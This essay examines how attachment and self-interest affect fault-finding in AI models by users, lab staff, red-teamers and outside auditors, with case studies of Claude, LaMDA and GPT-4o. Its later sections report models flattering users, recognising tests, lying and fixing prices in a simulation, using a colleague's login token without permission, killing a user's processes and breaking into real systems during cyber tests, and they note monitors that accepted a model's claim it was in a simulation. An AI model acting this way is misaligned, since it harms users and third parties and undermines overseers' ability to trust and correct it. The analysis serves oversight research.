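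The last complaint reminded another participant of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg had warned Henry Kissinger that people with access to secrets stop learning from anyone who lacks that access, because they keep wondering what an outsider would say with the same information. Lab staff have a similar excuse for ignoring critics, since they often know things the critics don't.

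Gao's account is valuable because it comes from inside a lab and criticises Gao's own employer as well as a rival. But it is one person's impression, posted where many readers were likely to agree, and it describes pressures more than particular decisions that went wrong. Researchers could check one of Gao's claims, that typical lab staff underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how often alignment will fail in alarming ways.

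Even if that is true, motivated reasoning may not be the reason. A shareholder would presumably like to believe that AI will improve quickly, so underestimating progress is not obviously self-serving. One reply pointed out that many people outside labs underestimate it too. The machine learning experts in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake, expecting too much of AI. Motivated reasoning better explains underestimating alignment failures, because doing so makes the work and the company look safer.

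Another participant suggested a different reason for misplaced confidence. If a lab's unreleased models behave much worse than its public ones, staff may sincerely describe a public model as well aligned because they are comparing it with something worse. Someone with no shares in the company and no particular loyalty to it could make the same mistake.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

A survey could compare how much risk industry and academic researchers expect from AI, but even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because researchers choose where to work. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 20%. If 40% of the relaxed researchers and 10% of the worried ones join industry labs, the average estimate is 5.6% inside the labs and 12.8% outside. Nobody has changed their mind, but the gap makes it look as though working at a lab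 makes people complacent.

Self-selection can also hide a real bias. Suppose instead that 10% of the relaxed researchers and 40% of the worried ones join, because the worried ones want to work on safety. The recruits' average estimate is 16.4%. If working at a lab then lowers everyone's estimate by a quarter, their average falls to 12.3%, still higher than the 9.2% average among researchers outside the labs. A survey would show that lab staff were more worried than academics, and the labs could cite it as proof of their objectivity.

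Lab employees who grow more worried may also leave, which would lower the average level of worry among those who stay. Academics are not a neutral comparison group either, since some hope to work at a lab and others depend on grants to study AI risk.

Labs could learn more by asking recruits for their estimates before they start and again each year. They could compare the changes with those among people who turned down an offer. This still wouldn't match random assignment, because people who decline an offer may already have been moving towards a different view. But it would separate the beliefs people brought with them from those they acquired later.

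### When a stake leads to alarm

A stake can also make people too pessimistic about AI. A safety researcher's funding and reputation may depend on AI being dangerous. Someone who resigned in protest has a motive to believe the protest was justified, and a critic with a large following may lose it by saying that things are going well. Such people can make the same mistakes as a lab employee in the opposite direction, for instance by questioning every reassuring result and accepting every worrying one.

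The experiment with buyers and sellers shows that a sceptical role does not guarantee accuracy. The buyer's advisers had reason to look for problems with the company, and their private valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Some people would accept a similar bias in AI safety to avoid missing a dangerous fault. But frequent false alarms use up investigators' time, and people may stop responding to them.

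The work of safety staff at an AI lab matters more if AI is dangerous, but it looks more successful if the lab's own models are safe. Safety staff may therefore exaggerate the danger from AI in general while underestimating the danger from the model they worked on.

Several people who replied to Gao argued about whether outside critics were just as biased. One said that lab staff could make almost the same accusation in return, leaving each side with only its prior beliefs, but still guessed that the distortion was greater inside labs. Gao agreed that the online community where they were writing was also distorted, roughly in the opposite direction, but considered it much closer to sane. Gao recommended spending time in both environments and trying to correct for the distortions of each. Another participant objected that people can easily see themselves as the sensible middle if they choose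 which extremes to compare themselves with.

In the company sale, averaging the two groups' valuations would have worked very well. The average was about $13.7 million, close to the experts' $14 million, because the two biases were almost equal in size. Nobody has shown that labs and their critics are wrong by equal amounts, and there is no expert panel that already knows the right answer.

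## Which faults users and developers report

A chatbot user who gets a bad answer can rephrase the question, correct the answer by hand or give up, and the developer learns nothing from any of these. The developer can fix the fault only if the user notices it, blames the system rather than themselves, and bothers to report it, and if the developer then believes the report.

Habituation can keep users from noticing a fault, and attachment can make them reluctant to report it. Users who identify with the system can do more damage by telling others who complain that they are using it wrong, and developers who identify with it can tell customers the same thing.

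### Whom people blame for an AI's errors

Many users blame themselves for AI errors of their own accord. Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray (2025), in *My Fault, Not the Machine's*, surveyed 630 users of generative AI, and 66.4% said they were primarily at fault for its errors. Biswas and colleagues welcome this as a sign that users take responsibility for their work. But a person can be responsible for a mistake that someone or something else caused. A lawyer who files a citation invented by a model should have checked it, but the model still caused the error. If the lawyer only resolves to check more carefully next time, the developer never learns of the model's error.

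People may take more of the blame when they work with an AI than when they work with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, but the description did not indicate which member was at fault. They then divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale. They assigned a person 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that person. In the first experiment, the share they assigned to themselves rose from 41 points with a human teammate to 48 with an AI.

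The second experiment suggests that one reason is that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act. This doesn't depend on affection, so self-blame could reduce reports even among users who feel none for the system. But the errors were imaginary, and participants were asked about moral responsibility, not whether to report a software fault. Nyilasy and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people readily blamed an AI, so the result may depend on presenting the AI as a teammate.

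Experience with AI may make users more forgiving. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenes in which an AI behaved badly, and the more knowledgeable users often faulted the human's prompts. One said the person "did not give clear parameters". Unclear prompts do cause bad answers, so these users will sometimes be right. But blaming the prompt also gives them a reason not to report the fault, even though they could write the most useful bug reports.

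Other users don't see a fault, and people don't usually report behaviour they regard as normal. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people who was responsible when chatbots used manipulative tactics such as excessive praise. Some blamed the company, some the chatbot and some themselves for not being more sceptical. One participant described the behaviour as simply the nature of such a system.

### Why users don't explain what went wrong

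Reporting a fault well takes effort. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users often gave a chatbot very little feedback, or abandoned the task, when explaining the problem didn't seem worth the effort. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) inspected 40 generative AI products and found that eight had no way to give feedback, and many others used a general form for bugs or customer satisfaction with only slight changes.

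Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023 and analysed ChatGPT's buttons for rating answers. They argue that the buttons encourage quick individual judgments and discourage discussion between users. A user who sees only her own bad answers can't tell whether other people are getting them too, which makes it easier for her to blame her prompts.

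Daily users in the survey were somewhat more likely than others to use the rating buttons. This is only weak evidence against the idea that heavy users stop giving feedback, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day also sees more faults. The survey could not measure the share of faults that each user reports, which is the relevant figure.

### How ratings can hide harm

Users sometimes approve of conversations that may be harming them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked for such cases in conversations with Claude. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it gives the user false beliefs, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it, for example by looking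 for conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model first filtered out conversations where the question barely arose, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm, and also for attachment and dependence. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

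According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe attachment, in which users said things like "I don't know who I am without you", appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Severe dependence, in which they could not get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. Mild forms of each appeared in about 1 in 150. Conversations with stronger signs of attachment or dependence were more likely to have the potential for disempowerment. These rates are for conversations, not people, and the first filter removed much of the coding work, so the study provides little evidence about developers who become attached to a model on the job.

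Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or judgments against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings.

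The study compared different conversations and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show that people changed their minds after living with the consequences. The model also identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. The result for false beliefs is also partly circular, because the evidence included statements such as "you've opened my eyes". Still, someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it.

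When users rate harmful conversations more highly than ordinary ones, a developer who looks for problems among the complaints will find fewer harmful conversations than one who reads the same number at random. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, ten of them harmful, and give a thumbs-up to 80% of the ordinary ones and 90% of the harmful ones. The developer receives 199 thumbs-down, and only one comes from a harmful conversation. A random sample of 199 conversations would include about two harmful ones.

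Ratings can also shape later models if developers train on them, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which labs use in training to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw disempowering replies from Claude, then kept the replies that the preference model scored highest. Doing so did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

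### Whether attachment reduces bug reports

No published study appears to have tested whether attachment changes how many faults people report or how good their reports are. Sharma and colleagues come close, but they measured thumbs-up ratings rather than fault reports, and they compared those ratings across kinds of harm, not between attached users and everyone else.

A lab could run the missing experiment by adapting Kirk and colleagues' trial, which randomly varied a model's warmth. Developers would work for a month with either a warm or a neutral version of the same coding model. Researchers would plant the same harmless faults in both, such as a summary that claims a test passed when it never ran. Engineers would grade the developers' fault reports for accuracy and detail without knowing which version each report concerned. At the end, the researchers would show each developer the faults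 that developer hadn't reported and ask whether they had noticed them.

Warm models also tend to flatter more, so a third group would need a warm version that doesn't flatter. If developers reported 12% of the faults in the neutral version and 6% in the warm one, the trial would need about 350 planted faults per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need somewhat more, because decisions made by the same developer are similar. Forty or fifty developers per group, with ten faults each, would be a reasonable start.

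### When Claude got worse

The evidence about how developers respond to reports is better, because Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the first. Users began to complain in August 2025. The problem looked like normal variation at first, but three separate bugs in the systems that run the models had caused it.

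*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) gives Anthropic's dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse in its last week. The other lasted from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of the reported problems.

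Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When users blamed their own prompts and reported nothing, staff therefore missed evidence that they could not easily get another way.

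The second decline affected Claude Code in spring 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced it to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Earlier internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much faster |
| Deleting old reasoning after a break | 26 March | 10 April | Reviews and tests missed a bug |
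| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in weeks of testing |

The second change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn, and Claude seemed to forget why it was doing things. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems through its tests or its employees' own use of the product.

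### Noise or loyalty

Noisy measurement explains much of the delay better than loyal staff dismissing the complaints would. After the limit on replies went live, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, for example, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. The test would need about 1,400 tasks for such a fall to be twice its standard error.

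Staff also had difficulty noticing the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. It appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Even employees who were sceptical of Claude could not report a fault that didn't appear in their version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

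But noise doesn't explain the first change. Anthropic's tests had shown that it made answers slightly worse, and users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company responded by making the setting easier to find, and took about a month to restore the old default. It may have misjudged what users wanted, since some had complained that Claude took too long to answer. It also had a commercial reason to favour the new default, which used less computing power at a time when demand was straining its capacity. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

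Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency. One developer, Muratcan Koylan, complained that the Claude Code team and some enthusiastic users had dismissed anyone who raised concerns, until "you start questioning the quality of your own work". This is one angry post, but it describes how a product's defenders could lead people who complain to blame themselves.

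Anthropic's account doesn't rule out loyalty, because a loyal employee would also readily put complaints down to "normal variation". The company could test for loyalty by giving staff a good and a degraded version of Claude Code without saying which was which. If staff noticed the decline in the test but had dismissed the same decline when customers complained of it, normal variation would no longer be enough to explain why they dismissed the complaints.

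### Devoted users who complain

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most prolific users led the complaints about Claude's decline. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, compared Claude's behaviour over several weeks. It found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing any code to editing almost at once. Laurenzo concluded that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering".

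Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from users, not reduced it. Cherny and Laurenzo could both be partly right. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning came three weeks too late to explain what Laurenzo described, and the new default took effect only on 4 March, after the shift had apparently begun.

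Experience probably helped these users, because they knew how Claude normally behaved. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, warned that novices would not catch the flaws in its code. But heavy users may be better at reporting changes than faults in general. Like the #Keep4o protesters, these users were objecting to something the company had changed, which made it easy to blame the company. When a fault has been there since launch, users have no earlier version to compare it with, and regular users may have learned to work around it.

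Loud complaints also don't show how serious a fault is. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found that the new Claude Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. The two companies measured different things, so both results could be correct, but a developer could not work out from them how much worse Claude had become. Anthropic gave credit for finding the faults to users who had sent reports from inside Claude Code or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

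### Reporting channels for outsiders

Most users report faults that interfere with their work, and a dangerous fault may never interfere. Outside researchers look for such faults deliberately, but they need somewhere to report them and assurance that the company won't sue. Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI is far behind software security in providing either. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, to help developers reproduce and sort them. They also want companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and legally protect researchers who follow agreed rules.

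The last proposal is a shared system for sending each report to everyone the fault may affect, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's models. If developers tend to explain faults away, such a system would also help by showing the reports to people who had no part in building the model.

Labs have adopted parts of this. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a prompt that reliably got past their safeguards on topics such as biological weapons. But both companies chose who could take part, and neither scheme took reports of other kinds of fault.

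## How closeness to a model affects red-teaming

Red-teamers look for faults that ordinary users never encounter or never report. Many work for the company that made the model. These employees may avoid tests that would expose faults in a system they like, but they also know its weaknesses better than most people do. Even testers with no feelings about a system tend to choose tests that it will pass.

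### Why testers choose tests that confirm

Someone who uses a positive test strategy checks an idea by looking for cases that fit it, and neglects cases that could prove it wrong. For software testers, the idea is usually that the program works. Suppose a specification says that a form accepts ages from 18 to 65. A tester who enters 30, 45 and 60 will probably find that all three work and learn very little. Entering −4 or the word "forty", which the specification doesn't mention, is more likely to reveal a fault.

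*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software. Participants tended to try only the functions the specification described. Expertise and a fuller specification reduced this tendency but didn't remove it.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, also varied whether the program contained errors. They found positive test bias in every condition, and in some cases the errors made it worse. Comments from testers who were asked to think aloud suggested that they took their ideas about what to test from the specification.

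*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) reviews later research and links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished software. It also reports that the same bias sometimes leads programmers to misidentify why a program failed. The review covered 65 papers and 37 biases, according to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025). Working in a group may not help. In an experiment in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, 12 people worked together on a hypothetical testing problem, which often led to groupthink.

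This bias could lead testers to find fewer faults. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of tests of specified behaviour reveal a fault, compared with 5% of all other tests. A tester who devotes 90 of 100 tests to specified behaviour can expect to find 1.4 faults, while one who splits them evenly can expect to find three. The first tester's choice may still suit most customers, who mainly use a program for what it is meant to do, but it suits a red team much less because red teams look for rare failures.

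None of these experiments compared people who had built a program with people who hadn't, so they don't show that closeness causes the bias. Closeness could plausibly add to the bias, since the people who built a model have the firmest ideas about what it is supposed to do. A language model's specification is also bound to be incomplete, because nobody can list everything people might ask. But expertise reduced the bias, and a lab's own staff are experts on its models.

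### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google assigned Blake Lemoine to test whether LaMDA was prejudiced, for instance against certain religions. According to NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, he kept talking to it about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said. In June 2022, Lemoine published a transcript and argued that LaMDA was sentient. Google suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules and later fired him.

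Lemoine's conversations about souls were a kind of positive test. A model trained on human writing will write movingly about its soul if a user brings up the subject, whether or not it has one. Lemoine could have checked whether LaMDA would argue just as fluently that it had no soul. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's impression to seeing a face in the moon. Lemoine did, however, call for experiments on whether LaMDA was conscious.

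Blake Lemoine was clearly attached to LaMDA. While on leave, he wrote "I miss you" to it on his blog. Yet he stayed interested in the prejudice he had been assigned to look for, which suggests that attachment doesn't simply stop people from finding faults.

Lemoine was still complaining about LaMDA weeks later. In an interview summarised in *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022), he said that LaMDA had mentioned fried chicken and waffles when asked to imitate a Black man from Georgia, and that it had called Muslims more violent than Christians. He said that the people building such systems were "blind" to these problems because they had never been poor or lived in communities of colour. Google said that LaMDA had gone through 11 ethics reviews.

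Lemoine blamed the engineers and their data for the prejudice, much as the #Keep4o protesters blamed OpenAI rather than the model. Attachment may have affected how he explained the fault without stopping him from reporting it. But he had just lost his job, which gave him another reason to criticise Google's engineers, and he may have found his examples before he grew attached. Nobody outside Google knows whether he avoided any tests once he believed LaMDA had feelings.

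His case is also unusual. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, some of the people who knew OpenAI's models best noticed something wrong with an update to GPT-4o that the company was preparing. OpenAI released it anyway and explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The table shows what the company knew before the launch.

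| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | None measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI informally calls the hands-on testing "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written principles for how its models should behave, and their job is to notice what the other checks miss. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers didn't identify it as the problem. Some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

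OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It chose to launch because the trial users liked the new version, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

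The trial was a poor check because OpenAI had partly trained the new version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please users should do well in such a trial, whether or not it is good for them.

Suppose, for example, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel something is off with 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. Their doubts about an update then raise the probability that it is seriously sycophantic from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that trial users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 70% of the others. Their approval raises the probability further, to 30%. On these made-up numbers, the trial that OpenAI treated as a reason to launch should have made it slightly more concerned.

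Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the experts. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to the people who had to decide, noting that models often behave oddly during development and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Even in the example above, 70% of updates with the same results would be fine, so a company that cancelled all of them would lose many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days and tested for sycophancy.

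This is direct evidence about lab staff, and it suggests that familiarity with a model helped some of them notice a fault. The evidence is limited because OpenAI didn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them. The company also wrote its account in hindsight, when a vague remark could look more like a warning than it had at the time.

OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the metrics look good. It also considered letting volunteers try some updates early. But the volunteers will probably include many enthusiasts, who may be slow to complain that a model flatters them too much.

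### Claude's part in its own evaluation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could use such access to distort the results. Anthropic also warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which would be over-reliance even if the model had no harmful goals.

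Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and said it had found no evidence of any. But it didn't specify which tests the model had worked on. If they included tests for such goals, the lack of evidence is less reassuring.

Other Claude models did much of the judging. Claude Opus 4.5 conducted and scored about 2,400 simulated investigations of its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 access to internal reports and asked for its overall assessment. Opus 4.5 credited the new model with "genuine progress on alignment", but criticised it for being too eager to finish tasks and for having weaker safeguards when it operated a computer's graphical interface. Anthropic found the assessment largely fair, but said that Claude did not yet have the skills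 to be an independent authority.

These criticisms suggest that Opus 4.5 did not simply favour its successor, though it based them on reports mostly from Anthropic's staff. For comparisons with rival models, Anthropic averaged scores from Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so any bias Claude had towards other Claude models would affect only one of the three scores. Opus 4.6 still ranked at or near the top.

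Using AI testers doesn't necessarily remove confirmation bias either. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* presents preliminary evidence that GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, showed this bias when designing software tests.

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on Opus 4.6 and other Claude models to evaluate Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had this among his main concerns. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model, but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable one.

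However, Anthropic could hardly have done the assessment without AI. It generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read only hundreds or thousands of them in hundreds of hours of work. A more modest precaution would be to have another company's model, or an engineer who hadn't worked with Opus 4.6, review every change Opus 4.6 made to the tests of itself.

### What outsiders add

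Outside testers had little time with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Designing experiments to get around this would have taken Apollo much longer. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and agreed with Anthropic that its work was not evidence either way.

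A third group, Andon Labs, found more, although it was mainly measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending machine business. The model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors, and it did such things more often than earlier models. Anthropic thought the instructions might have encouraged this behaviour, because they told the model to do what it took to maximise profits.

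Outside review can also help before the reviewers have read anything, because preparing transcripts for them can reveal gaps in a developer's own search. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

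The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know about it when it published the system card in February. Anthropic, not METR, found the missing transcripts, but it might not have if it hadn't had to prepare material for someone else.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is fairly reassuring, but AI reviewers can share a model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested some of its new AI monitors on the incidents, the monitors missed the one Anthropic considered most worrying because they accepted the model's written reasoning that it was in a simulation.

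Anthropic's staff were also persuaded at first. In July, the company said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

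Anthropic says it made the original mistake because it wanted to report the incidents quickly. But the first explanation was also more flattering, because it made the incidents look more like operational failures than faults in the models. Anthropic's staff corrected it, though by then they had reason to expect that METR would examine the same transcripts. METR's investigation is due to last at least eight weeks, and Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information.

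Tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the rules. The omission resembles the positive test strategy, because testers had not checked what a model would do when the exercise itself was faulty. An outside partner also contributed to the problem. It had built all the exercises involved, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

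### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outsiders may be less independent than they look if the company they examine chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants.

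- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

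| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution itself also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

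Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They found weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The repeat visits could also have been a strong deterrent. If each reading had a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have had about an 89% chance of at least one being checked.

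A similar system for AI would let a regulator assign testers to labs, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. The regulator would have fewer testers to choose from, since few organisations can do this work. Testers can also depend on labs for more than money. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on labs for income, but in this case it still depended on Anthropic for access to the model before release.

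The Gujarat reform might also have less effect on AI testers because it dealt largely with dishonesty. The usual price of an audit was often too low to pay for proper measurements, and many auditors seem to have made up their results. Repeat visits can catch invented numbers, but they may do less about the sincere bias that experiments on auditors have found. Rechecking is also harder for AI testers, because no instrument can settle whether a model is deceptive, while engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a fairly clear answer.

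### What insiders do better

Before Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic's staff used it for everyday work and made hundreds of observations about its behaviour. One employee asked it to submit some code, but it had no access to the necessary account. It found a colleague's misplaced login token and used it without asking. In another case, a process it had started seemed broken, so it shut down everything the user was running on that system.

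An outsider would have had trouble discovering these faults in a few days of simulated tests. When the AI Security Institute showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, the model picked out the test 80% of the time. A model that can recognise tests may behave better in them than at work, so staff who give it real work have an important advantage in finding its faults.

The reports from Anthropic staff are evidence against the idea that people who use a model every day stop finding fault with it. But Anthropic had asked staff several times to report worrying behaviour, and they may say less when nobody asks. An AI monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions also found incidents that staff hadn't reported, although these were of the same kinds that staff had described.

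Outsiders can get some of the same advantages if a lab cooperates. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report, it received an unredacted copy and answers to more than two dozen questions. But an outsider who spent months doing ordinary work with an unreleased model would probably become something of an insider.

A lab that uses both groups could also estimate how many faults they have both missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish:

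estimated total = (found by insiders × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both

If insiders find 40 faults, outsiders find 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The two groups have found 45 between them, so about 15 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are easy for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Outsiders would have to work without seeing the insiders' list, so they might spend much of their three days rediscovering faults the lab already knew about.

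## How well labs judge the danger of their own models

At Anthropic, specialist teams test what a model can do and write up the results, another team criticises the write-up, and the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer decide how dangerous the model is. All of them work for the company that wants to release the model, so attachment, habit or self-interest could make them worry too little. It is hard to tell whether they do, because even a dangerous model might, by luck, never cause a catastrophe.

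### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, so anyone can keep score. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose she gives ten events an 80% chance each, and seven of them happen. Her score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. With a perfectly calibrated forecast of 70%, she would have scored 0.21. A forecaster who knew nothing about the weather could score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

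Scoring labs' forecasts works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing one, and one lab correctly estimates 1% while another estimates 0.1%. There is about a 60% chance that 50 models will cause no catastrophe. In that case, the second lab gets the better score, 0.000001 against 0.0001, although it understated the danger tenfold. The first lab would score better only if a catastrophe happened.

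Researchers can still score forecasts of more ordinary events, such as whether a model will be able to do a certain job by a certain date. Anthropic asked its staff for such a forecast in early 2026, but in a form that nobody could score properly.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's policy at the time required a fuller safety case for any model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The company could easily rule this out for models that scored below set thresholds on benchmark tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds. On one task, the model sped up low-level code 427-fold with the help of an experimental set-up, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees.

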